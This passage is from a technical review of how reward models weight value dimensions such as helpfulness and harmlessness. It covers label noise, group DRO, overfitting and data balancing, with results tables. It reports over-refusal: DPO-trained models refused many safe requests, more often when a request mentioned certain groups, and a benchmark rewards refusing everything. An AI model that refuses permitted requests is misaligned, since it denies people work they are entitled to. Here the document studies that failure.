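Repeated labels give another estimate of the floor. Suppose two annotators from the same pool label each pair, without ties, and agree on a share A of pairs. The floor is lowest, at 2(1 − A) ln 2, when the pool splits evenly on some pairs and is unanimous on the rest. It is highest when the level of disagreement is the same on every pair. For 80% agreement, the floor is between 0.28 and 0.35. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers would give about 0.51 to 0.56, although the two groups weren't one pool, as the calculation assumes.

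*TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 pairs of answers and more than 90% between language models. The models' labels therefore have a lower noise floor, but models can agree because they share a bias, so this isn't evidence that the labels are right.

Other datasets report a chance-corrected score such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues measured it before and after they improved the labelling process, and again after removing the most contested samples:

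| Dimension | Initial labels | Improved process | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

The initial figure for helpfulness is typical. *Play Favorites* (2025) found 0.47 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and *SHARD* (2026) found a kappa of 0.48 when three workers compared answers to each of 50 prompts. The figure for coherence is low partly because almost all the answers were coherent, with a mean rating of 3.64 out of 4, and kappa tends to be low when ratings vary little.

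Agreement about harm can be lower and depends on the type of harm. In *DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harms to disabled people, kappa for labelling an answer harmful or safe averaged 0.31. It was 0.09 for pity and 0.18 for erasure, and highest for physical harm and stereotyping. Each annotator rated prompts highest in categories close to their own experience of disability, so some of the disagreement probably reflects knowledge that other annotators lacked. A single floor for "harmlessness" would average over these differences.

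Random errors and real disagreement can produce the same floor but call for different responses. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets. Annotators favoured opposite answers in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four labels per pair, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs with only slight preferences or ties. The researchers then classified the causes in a sample, allowing several per pair. Errors in the answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Disagreement over length contributed to 38% and 44%, respectively. In MultiPref, annotators disagreed more often about which of two refusals was better (20%) than about whether to refuse at all (5%).

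If people disagree about two answers because they want different things, a single reward model should give the answers similar scores, but ordinary training doesn't reliably produce this result. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on majority labels from MultiPref. The models gave the higher-scoring answer an average probability of 79% on pairs where annotators agreed and 66% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67% and 58%.

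Majority voting also makes the floor look lower than it is. If 70% of people favour refusing, a majority of five random annotators favours it 84% of the time, and the apparent floor falls from 0.611 to 0.445. A developer who plans to subtract floors should therefore keep the individual labels.

### Comparisons filed under the wrong dimension

A dimension's labels can also be consistent but measure something other than that dimension. The floor doesn't reveal this, because a specialist can still reach a low loss on such labels.

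Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited HH-RLHF for problems of this kind. They read 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations that workers had preferred as more harmless, and sorted them by what the model actually did:

| Preferred conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Refuses for safety reasons or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Fails to answer, for example with nonsense or by repeating the question | 44.5% |
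| Contains harmful content | 43.7% |

These shares aren't error rates, because workers had to choose between two answers, and a harmful answer can still be the less harmful of the two. But the comparisons do little to teach a reward model to distinguish a considered refusal from a failure to understand the question. Some prompts, such as one asking whether time flows only forward, had nothing to do with harm. The authors sorted the conversations themselves and read each one only once, so the exact shares are uncertain.

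Chehbouni and colleagues then used DPO to train three older language models on the helpfulness data alone and on the full dataset. They tested the models on XSTest and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases:

| Model | Safe requests refused, helpfulness data | Safe requests refused, full data | Unsafe requests refused, full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 44.2% |
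| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 62.5% |

The harmlessness data made the models refuse more unsafe requests, which they almost never refused after training on helpfulness alone. But the models also refused many safe requests, and how often they did so depended on which group the request mentioned. Among safe prompts about discrimination, GPT-2 refused 92% of those mentioning African Americans and 30% of those containing the word "young". More weight on this dimension would probably make both problems worse, whether the weight came from raw or excess loss.

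Assigning answers to the wrong dimension is easier to avoid when the dataset's creators design each answer to represent one dimension. In a check of 200 scenarios for *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026), annotators confirmed that 98.3% of the labels matched the intended dimension. They saw the proposed label before judging it, which makes agreement more likely.

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) bounds the effect of assigning some people to the wrong group. If the recorded group has the right size but is missing a share γ of its true members, a fairness constraint that holds for the recorded group can be violated by up to γ for the true group, provided the constrained measure differs by at most 1 between examples. By the same argument, if a developer has misfiled 10% of the honesty comparisons and losses lie between 0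 and 1, the true honesty loss can be up to 0.1 higher than the measured one. Worst-dimension training could then easily pick the wrong dimension, since the losses of different dimensions are often closer than that.

The same researchers tested two methods for handling wrong group labels. One enforces the fairness rules for every group composition within distance γ of the recorded one. The other uses a small, carefully labelled sample to estimate how often each group is mistaken for each other group. They trained classifiers on census and credit data with three groups each and randomly changed 10% to 50% of the group labels. As more labels were changed, methods that treated the recorded groups as correct increasingly violated the fairness rules for the true groups. Both robust methods met the rules on average at every noise level, but they made more classification errors, especially the first.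 For a reward model, the carefully labelled sample could be a few hundred comparisons that experts have sorted by dimension.

### Discarding outliers and inferring groups

Subtracting a floor corrects a whole dimension but leaves each wrong label in place. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) instead ignores the examples with the highest losses in each batch, assuming that many are errors, and applies a worst-case objective to the rest. It doesn't use group labels during training. Its simplest objective, CVaR, is the average loss on the worst fraction of examples.

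Zhai and colleagues first showed that outliers were the problem. They removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in COMPAS, in five rounds that each discarded the 200 with the highest losses. Worst-case training, which had been erratic and less accurate than ordinary training, became stable. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training changed only slightly and worst-case training deteriorated badly. They went on to compare worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on COMPAS, on photographs of faces and on online comments:

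| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

DORO improved on plain CVaR each time, though the confidence intervals overlap on CivilComments. The researchers used group labels to choose the best model on validation data and found no satisfactory way to choose it without those labels. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

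The method suits data with rare labelling errors better than preference data. On the face data, it worked best when it discarded 0.5% of examples, while annotators can disagree on a third of preference pairs. If harmlessness labels favour refusing 70–30 and the model leans the same way, the comparisons where annotators preferred an answer have the highest losses. Discarding the worst 20% of comparisons changes the split to 87.5–12.5, so the model becomes more confident because most of the minority's labels are gone. Discarding examples from a batch that mixes dimensions could also remove almost all of a small dimension with high losses. Zhai and colleagues suggest extending the idea to group DRO but don't test it.

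When comparisons have no dimension labels, a method can try to infer the groups. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) does this while training a policy. A classifier divides the policy's answers into two groups so that their average returns differ as much as possible, and the policy then trains to raise the average return while narrowing the gap between the groups. The method also penalizes drift from the starting model less on the harder group.

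The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with their method and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a policy trained by standard reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty. Their policy won 40% and lost 26% of comparisons on harmful prompts, and won 30% and lost 7% on helpful ones. Without the inferred groups, it won 31% and lost 30% on harmful prompts, so the groups seem to account for most of the gain. The full method only tied with DPO on harmful prompts.

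However, the groups represent easy and hard cases, not helpfulness and harmlessness. A similar classifier applied to a reward model's losses would tend to put badly labelled comparisons in the hard group, and worst-case training would then focus on them. Inferring groups also makes the noise problem harder because a developer can't estimate a floor for a dimension without knowing which comparisons belong to it.

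### When to relabel instead

One objection to excess loss is that it hides bad data collection. If a company labels honesty carelessly, honesty gets a high loss floor, a small excess and little weight, and the training report shows no problem. Under the raw rule, the high loss would at least remain visible.

This is a good objection to subtracting a floor without looking into its cause. The floor depends on the instructions, the annotators and the pairs as well as on the value itself. In HelpSteer2, kappa for coherence more than doubled after Wang and colleagues clarified such questions as whether coherence should take earlier turns into account, added at least two human reviews per rating and removed unreliable annotators. Part of the gain is mechanical, since they collected up to five ratings, kept the three that agreed most and discarded about half of all ratings overall. Such selection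 can remove honest disagreement along with mistakes.

Better labels can also improve the finished reward model. With the same 70-billion-parameter starting model, training on the original HelpSteer gave 56.8% on the safety part of RewardBench, and HelpSteer2 gave 92.8%. HelpSteer2 also had different prompts and stronger answers, so the labels can't account for all of the 36-point gain, but few changes to the weights would be likely to produce a gain that large.

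Removing bad annotators may not be enough to fix noisy labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how consistently people judged related cases of possible harm. Most were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied smoothly from person to person, so there was no distinct group of careless workers to exclude.

A developer can cheaply test where the noise comes from by having careful annotators relabel a few hundred pairs from the dimension with the highest floor, with clearer instructions and without seeing the old labels. If they agree with one another much more than the original annotators did, the floor came largely from labelling errors, and relabelling the rest will help more than reweighting. If they still disagree after discussing the cases, the floor reflects real disagreement, and the developer can subtract it or split the dimension into narrower questions.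 If they agree that many pairs have nothing to do with the dimension, the developer should move those pairs elsewhere before calculating any weights.

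## Overfitting the worst dimension

A reward model can do badly on new comparisons in a dimension with clean labels because it had too few comparisons to learn from. Worst-dimension training can make this worse, since the dimension with the highest loss is often also the smallest, and extra weight makes the model train on the same few comparisons repeatedly. If training draws as many comparisons as the dataset contains, each comparison in a dimension with share s of the data and weight w is drawn w/s times on average. In the second round of HH-RLHF, only 2,000 of 54,000 comparisons (3.7%) concerned harmlessness. If harmlessness had a weight of 60%, the model would train on each harmlessness comparison about 16 times on average and would never train on about two-thirds of the helpfulness comparisons.

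After enough repeats, a large network can memorise a pair from details unrelated to harm. Its training loss on harmlessness then falls, and the multiplicative-weights update, which uses training losses, shifts weight to other dimensions. Suppose harmlessness has a loss of 0.10 on its training pairs and 0.80 on held-out pairs, while helpfulness has 0.45 on both. Harmlessness is the worst dimension on new comparisons, but with a step size of 1, ten updates at these losses would cut its weight from 60% to 4%. Restoring the weight wouldn't help much, because the model has little left to learn from pairs it already fits.

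### Group DRO with and without regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues found this problem in classifiers that learn shortcuts. They used three tasks, and in each the shortcut fails for a rare group:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 photographs show a waterbird on land.
- CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities. The model has to tell blond hair from dark, and 1,387 photographs show blond men.
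- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences. The model has to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, but in 1,521 pairs the second sentence contains one and still follows.

In HH-RLHF, preferring the answer that complies is a similar shortcut, and harmlessness is the smaller group on which it fails.

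The researchers fine-tuned a standard image network, ResNet-50, and a standard language model, BERT, with average training and with group DRO. They then repeated the experiments with two kinds of regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. One was an ℓ2 penalty on large parameter values, set to 1,000 or 10,000 times its usual strength. The other was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes over the data, or epochs. These were the accuracies on the worst group of the test set, in per cent:

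| Task | Regularisation | Average training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong ℓ2 penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

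With standard settings, every model classified at least 99% of its worst training group correctly. A model with almost no training loss on any group is close to optimal for both average loss and worst-group loss, so group DRO had almost nothing to correct. It made no difference on CelebA and very little on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues don't discuss the exception, Waterbirds, where group DRO gained 17 points even though both models fitted the training data perfectly.

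Regularisation alone made average training worse for the rare groups in both image tasks. A model that can't fit everything has to make errors somewhere, and average training puts them in the smallest group, where they add least to the average loss. Group DRO spreads the errors differently, and with early stopping it lowered average test accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points compared with average training. The MultiNLI results are the most relevant to reward models, which are usually language models. A stronger ℓ2 penalty didn't help BERT, so the whole gain on that task came from stopping early.

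### Adjusting for the size of a group

Even with a strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore changed the objective to

min_θ max_i [ L_i(θ) + C/√n_i ],

where n_i is the number of training examples in group i and C is a constant that the developer tunes. The added term estimates how much higher the loss will be on new examples. It doesn't depend on the model, so it has no gradient and works only through the weights, by making a small group look worse than its training loss suggests. With C = 2, the term is 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for the largest Waterbirds group, which has 3,498 photographs. The algorithm therefore tries to push the small group's training loss 0.23 below the large group's.

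This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points with almost no loss in average accuracy. Setting C = 4 overcompensated on Waterbirds and hurt performance on the larger groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) applies the same adjustment with C = 5 to models that make predictions from tables.

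Preference datasets are larger, so the same constant has less effect. With C = 2, the 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF get terms of 0.006 and 0.010, while a dimension with 2,000 comparisons gets 0.045. The adjustment also gives a small dimension more weight, which means its comparisons are repeated more often, so regularisation is still needed.

### Why weights fade in a model that fits everything

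In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, with fixed class weights in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early on, but after 1,000 epochs, the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs had no clear relation to the class weights. They also fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases. Under the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. An ℓ2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, didn't.

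The effect of the weights fades slowly because score gaps grow only with the logarithm of training time. Suppose that two comparisons depend on separate features, so training on one doesn't change the score gap on the other. Once a model orders a pair correctly by a wide gap m, the gradient of the logarithmic loss is about w·e^(−m), where w is the pair's weight. After t units of training, the gap is about ln(wt). If one pair has 256 times the weight of another, its gap therefore stays larger by ln 256, or about 5.5, however long training continues. With weights of 256 and 1, the gaps are 12.5 and 6.9 at t = 1,000, and 19.4 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. Their ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.4 and eventually approaches 1. When a new pair contains both features and they favor different answers, this ratio determines which answer scores higher, so the influence of the weights gradually disappears.

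Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analysed this effect formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended the theory to weights that change during training, including those of group DRO, in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. Their proof is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. Whatever the weights are, each gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one model reachable by such steps fits every example exactly. Training that brings the loss to zero must therefore end at the same model as average training. They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks. They also show that a weak ℓ2 penalty doesn't help. If the penalised model's training loss still falls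 below ε, its predictions differ from those of average training by at most order √ε. The penalty has to be strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

These theorems assume very long training and either linear models or extremely wide networks, so they describe a limit that a real run may never reach. They also require labels that one model can fit. The weights keep their effect however long training lasts if two dimensions label the same pair in opposite ways, as can happen in UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF is closer to the theorems' setting because its dimensions have separate pairs.

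### Balancing the data instead

If the worst group does badly mainly because it is small, a developer might get most of the benefit by balancing the groups once and leaving the weights alone. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested two ways of doing this. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. Balanced sampling keeps all the data but draws each group equally often. The researchers tried 50 combinations of settings per method and dataset, and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The resulting worst-group test accuracies, in per cent, were:

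| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Balanced sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. Without that task, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too blunt for MultiNLI, where the shortcut helps with only a small part of the data. Subsampling keeps about 9,000 of MultiNLI's 206,000 examples.

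Average training also did far better than in the earlier experiments. Sagawa and colleagues had reported 63.7% for it on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA in their comparison of tuned models. Much of the apparent benefit of a robust objective may therefore come from careful tuning against the worst group. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, group DRO's mean fell by 14.9 points and subsampling's by 10.4. When they allowed only weak regularisation, group DRO lost 10.3 points, balanced sampling lost 12.0 and subsampling lost 1.5. Subsampling shows the model each rare example no more often than any other, so it avoids the repeats that lead to memorisation.

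Later work qualifies this advice. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes instead of the groups and trained without early stopping. Balanced sampling and reweighting both raised worst-group accuracy at first, but on CelebA and CivilComments it then fell back to roughly the level of unbalanced training. They attribute this to overfitting the rare group within the smaller class. Subsampling avoided the drop on those datasets but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, because cutting the larger class to less than a third of its size also removed most of a small group inside it. A developer who cuts helpfulness data to match harmlessness could likewise lose most of the examples of an unusual kind of request. LaBonte and colleagues got better results on Waterbirds and CivilComments by discarding part of the larger class and then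 sampling the classes equally.

It also matters whether adaptive weights are applied by reweighting or resampling. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022) compared the two in group DRO in *On-Demand Sampling*. With standard regularisation, switching to resampling raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 76.9% to 86.4% on Waterbirds. They take this as evidence that strong regularisation isn't essential. But with early stopping on MultiNLI, resampling reached only 43.1%, against 77.7% for reweighting. The collapse of balanced sampling in longer runs also suggests that resampling can delay overfitting without preventing it.

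In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), the choice of balancing method greatly changed worst-group accuracy but barely changed average accuracy, so a developer watching only the average would miss the difference. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that group DRO generally beat retraining the last layer on balanced data, but required more compute. It also warns that a group with too few examples may not represent the population it was drawn from, which limits what any reweighting can achieve. Results also depend on how the data is divided into groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), group DRO and resampling helped under some groupings and lowered worst-group accuracy under others.

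### How many comparisons the worst case needs

Learning theory gives a rough idea of how much data a reward model needs to do well on every value dimension. The amount depends on d, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If a reward model's score is a linear function of fixed features, d is the number of features. With two features, the model can order two suitably chosen pairs of answers in all four ways, but it can't order any three pairs in all eight ways.

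Learning a single dimension to within ε of the best possible error takes on the order of d/ε² comparisons, so learning k dimensions separately takes dk/ε². Sampling adaptively, which means deciding during training which dimension to draw from next, reduces the total to about

(d + k)/ε².

For a linear score on 4,096 features, with four dimensions and ε = 0.05, 1/ε² is 400. Learning each dimension separately then needs 4,096 × 4 × 400, or about 6.6 million comparisons, while adaptive sampling needs (4,096 + 4) × 400, or about 1.6 million. Both formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors, so the fourfold saving is more meaningful than the totals. They also cover the hardest possible data, and real reward models learn useful rankings from far fewer comparisons.

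Sharing one model across the dimensions saves comparisons. The algorithm needs the comparisons that depend on d only once, rather than once per dimension, plus about 1/ε² per dimension to check how well the model does there. Estimating an error rate to within 0.05 takes a few hundred comparisons, however large the model is. In the algorithm of Haghtalab and colleagues, each round draws one new comparison for the model from a dimension chosen according to the current weights. To update the weights, the algorithm draws one comparison from every dimension and reuses that set for k rounds, so it averages about two comparisons per round.

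They proved the additive bound for a finite list of models, with the logarithm of the list's length in place of d. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, then proved it for any class with VC dimension d, and Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, reached nearly the same bound at the same time. The algorithm outputs a random choice among several models, however, and Zhang and colleagues show that for some problems, requiring one fixed model from the original class brings the number of samples needed back to dk/ε².

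When one classifier is best for all dimensions and labels are wrong at a limited rate, a single dimension needs only about d/ε comparisons. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that learning several dimensions together under these conditions requires on the order of k/ε² additional comparisons, unless learning each separately takes fewer. For the linear reward model above, this adds only about 1,600 comparisons to a base of 82,000. The increase would matter more for a simple model with many value dimensions.

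All these results assume that each draw is a new comparison. Training on a fixed dataset breaks this assumption, because drawing the same 2,000 harmlessness pairs again provides no new information about harm. The theory is therefore more useful for collecting data than for reweighting it. Labelling doesn't have to respond to the model continuously. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) gives an algorithm that comes close to the (d + k)/ε² bound with about √k rounds of collection, ignoring logarithmic factors. For four dimensions, that suggests collecting an initial batch, measuring the model and then ordering more labels where it is weak.

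### What changes for reward models

Developers often train reward models for a single epoch, while the worst failures described above come from runs of dozens or hundreds of epochs. Training for a single epoch works like early stopping, and it also makes the losses used in the weight update more reliable. If the algorithm measures the loss on each batch before taking a gradient step on it, the model hasn't yet seen those comparisons, so their loss is close to a held-out loss.

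This holds only if each comparison appears once. Resampling violates that condition because it repeats comparisons from the small dimension. Reweighting doesn't repeat them, but in the second-round HH-RLHF example it would multiply each harmlessness loss by 16, which makes the training steps noisy. Even a single epoch includes some repetition. Several HH-RLHF comparisons come from the same conversation, and when a developer forms all six pairs from four UltraFeedback answers, each answer appears three times.

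Pretraining helps because the model doesn't have to learn language from 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. But the model can still memorise those comparisons even if the pretrained network is frozen and only the last layer is trained. A linear score on 4,096 features can fit any labels on 2,000 pairs, as long as the feature differences between the two answers are linearly independent across pairs. The last layer therefore needs its own penalty or early stopping.

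A small dimension may also cover too narrow a range of cases. *TPO* (2026) points out that group DRO, as preference researchers have used it, protects against changes in the mixture of groups but assumes the data within each group stay the same. Policy training violates this assumption by producing new kinds of answers. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), a method that did very well on the original Waterbirds test lost about 35% of its worst-group accuracy when the mix of species in the rare groups changed. A reward model that learned harmlessness from one style of attack could fail similarly on another.

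Some methods deliberately train on the small set alone for part of training. *PAFO* (2026) first trains a reward model on everyone's comparisons, which mostly teaches it the majority's preferences, and then continues training on only the minority's. The first stage gives the second a good starting point, but a long second stage would still overfit the minority's comparisons.

### Safeguards

The most direct remedy is to set aside some comparisons from each dimension and update the weights with the loss on those. In the opening example, the held-out loss for harmlessness is 0.80, so the algorithm would keep its weight high. But if the model has already memorised the training pairs, extra weight can't reduce the held-out loss, and the weights keep moving in the same direction. Ten updates at those losses would raise the harmlessness weight from 60% to 98%, so held-out updates need a limit on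 the weights. The convergence proof also no longer applies, because the model minimises one set of losses while the algorithm uses another to update the weights.

A developer can limit repetition by capping a dimension's weight at R times its share of the data, so that each comparison appears at most R times on average. With R = 4 and a share of 3.7%, the cap is about 15%. Training then protects only against weights below the cap, which is a weaker guarantee but one the data can support. Mixture balancing has a similar effect. If a developer cuts 52,000 helpfulness comparisons to 8,000 and then samples both dimensions equally, each harmlessness comparison appears four times as often as a remaining helpfulness comparison, instead of 26 times.

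Softer limits penalise uneven weights. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the group weights and equal weights. As with the moving average of Panaganti and colleagues, the weights are then proportional to an exponential of the current losses, here exp(L_i/λ). If three dimensions have a loss of 0.45 and a fourth has 0.65, the fourth gets 71% of the weight at λ = 0.1 and 33% at λ = 0.5. *STaR-DRO* (2026) instead caps the multiplier on each group's loss. It proposes extending the method to preference data. According to the paper, groups there are likely to have even fewer examples, and heavy reweighting is likely to amplify noise.

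Early stopping has the strongest experimental support among these methods, but it needs held-out comparisons for every dimension. Small held-out sets make the choice of stopping point unreliable. With 200 held-out harmlessness comparisons and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 3 points, so the best of many saved models may have scored highest only by chance. Estimating the selected model's true accuracy requires a separate test set.

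Most of the evidence for early stopping and caps comes from classifiers. Rebalancing and collecting more data have more direct support, since both improved safety accuracy in Su and colleagues' reward-model experiments. A developer can check whether more labels are likely to help by training once on half of the weak dimension's comparisons and once on all of them. If held-out accuracy is clearly higher with the full set, new comparisons will probably improve accuracy more than further passes over the old ones.

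## Experiments that weight dimensions during preference training

There are fewer experiments on preference data than on classifiers, and nearly all of the preference experiments use DPO, which trains a policy with an implicit reward model. AutoMixAlign balances separate tasks such as coding and safety, GR-DPO balances groups of people, and MGDA-Decoupled balances the four UltraFeedback ratings.

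### AutoMixAlign

Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, combine preference datasets that each target one task. They first train a specialist on each dataset with DPO and store its loss on every comparison. They then train one generalist to solve

min_θ max_i (1/n_i) Σ_{z ∈ D_i} max(L(θ, z) − L(θ_i, z), 0),

where D_i is the dataset for task i, n_i is its size and θ_i is its specialist. This is worst-dimension training on excess loss, with a clip. Once the generalist's loss on a comparison falls below the specialist's, that comparison has no further influence on training.

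Corrado and colleagues clip the excess loss on each comparison. Clipping each task's average excess loss would be more natural, but they avoid it because a small batch gives a biased estimate of the clipped average's gradient. Their objective is therefore an upper bound on the one they wanted, and the bound can be loose when labels are noisy, as with the clipped tokens in DoReMi. The stored losses also come from the comparisons the specialists trained on, so a specialist that memorised its labels would set too low a target.

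The method has two versions. The reweighting version draws equally from every task, multiplies each task's mean clipped excess by a weight, and updates the weights with the multiplicative weights algorithm. The resampling version draws more comparisons from tasks with higher weights and counts each comparison equally. Its update comes from EXP3 and multiplies task i's weight q_i by exp(E_i / q_i), where E_i is the task's mean clipped excess in the batch.

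The division by q_i suits EXP3's usual setting, in which each round draws a single comparison. But the experiments used batches of 256, nearly all of which contained every one of the two or three tasks. The division then inflates the updates for tasks with little weight, and the weights stop moving when E_i / q_i is the same for every task. If two tasks keep excess losses of 0.10 and 0.05, their weights settle near 67% and 33%, whereas ordinary multiplicative weights would keep shifting weight to the first. In practice, the resampling version therefore puts less weight on the worst dimension than worst-dimension training would.

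### Results on three mixtures of tasks

Corrado and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, a language model that had learned to follow instructions but had no preference training. They used three mixtures of data:

- helpfulness and coding, from Chatbot Arena and CodeUltraFeedback
- helpfulness and harmlessness, from UltraFeedback and SafeRLHF
- helpfulness, coding and harmlessness, from Chatbot Arena, CodeUltraFeedback and SafeRLHF.

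They measured helpfulness with IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions, and AlpacaEval, which reports how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's. MBPP and HumanEval measured coding, and Toxigen measured the share of responses that aren't toxic. The table gives each mixture's mean over the benchmarks, in per cent. "Averaged specialists" means a model whose parameters are the plain average of the specialists' parameters.

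| | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.08 | 31.85 | 39.18 |
| Pooled data | 35.14 | 49.37 | 50.95 |
| Equal sampling of tasks | 35.47 | 53.21 | 44.96 |
| Averaged specialists | 39.43 | 50.51 | 51.50 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 41.75 | 53.50 | 54.38 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 40.19 | 53.81 | 53.18 |

AutoMixAlign had the highest average on every mixture. With all three tasks, the reweighting version beat pooled data by 3.4 points and equal sampling by 9.4. With only helpfulness and harmlessness, the better version beat equal sampling by 0.6 points.

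A mean over benchmarks isn't what the method tries to improve, however. A closer measure is how far the model falls short of the relevant specialist on its worst task. Averaging the two benchmarks for helpfulness and the two for coding gives these largest shortfalls, in percentage points:

| | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 11.9 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
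| Equal sampling of tasks | 10.7 | 0.2 | 22.0 |
| Averaged specialists | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 1.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 3.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Across all three tasks, the reweighting version has the best average but barely beats pooled data on its worst task, because 4% of its Toxigen responses were toxic. The resampling version does best on the worst task. Averaging the specialists' parameters, which needs no joint training, also does fairly well on the worst task in two of the three mixtures.

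Toxigen is an imperfect measure of harmlessness because refusals aren't toxic, so a model can score 100% by refusing everything. The safety specialist scored 100%, while its IFEval score fell from 35.3% to 29.0%. The experiments didn't test for needless refusals.

### Adaptive weights or clipping

AutoMixAlign differs from equal sampling in two ways: it adapts the weights and it clips the loss. Corrado and colleagues also removed each feature separately on the three-task mixture, which makes it possible to compare their effects:

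| | Ordinary loss | Clipped excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 44.96 | 52.61 and 52.05 |
| Adaptive weights, reweighting | 52.61 | 54.38 |
| Adaptive weights, resampling | 51.42 | 53.18 |

Either clipping the loss or using adaptive weights is enough to get most of the gain. With the loss already clipped, adaptive weights add only 1.8 points with reweighting and 1.1 points with resampling.

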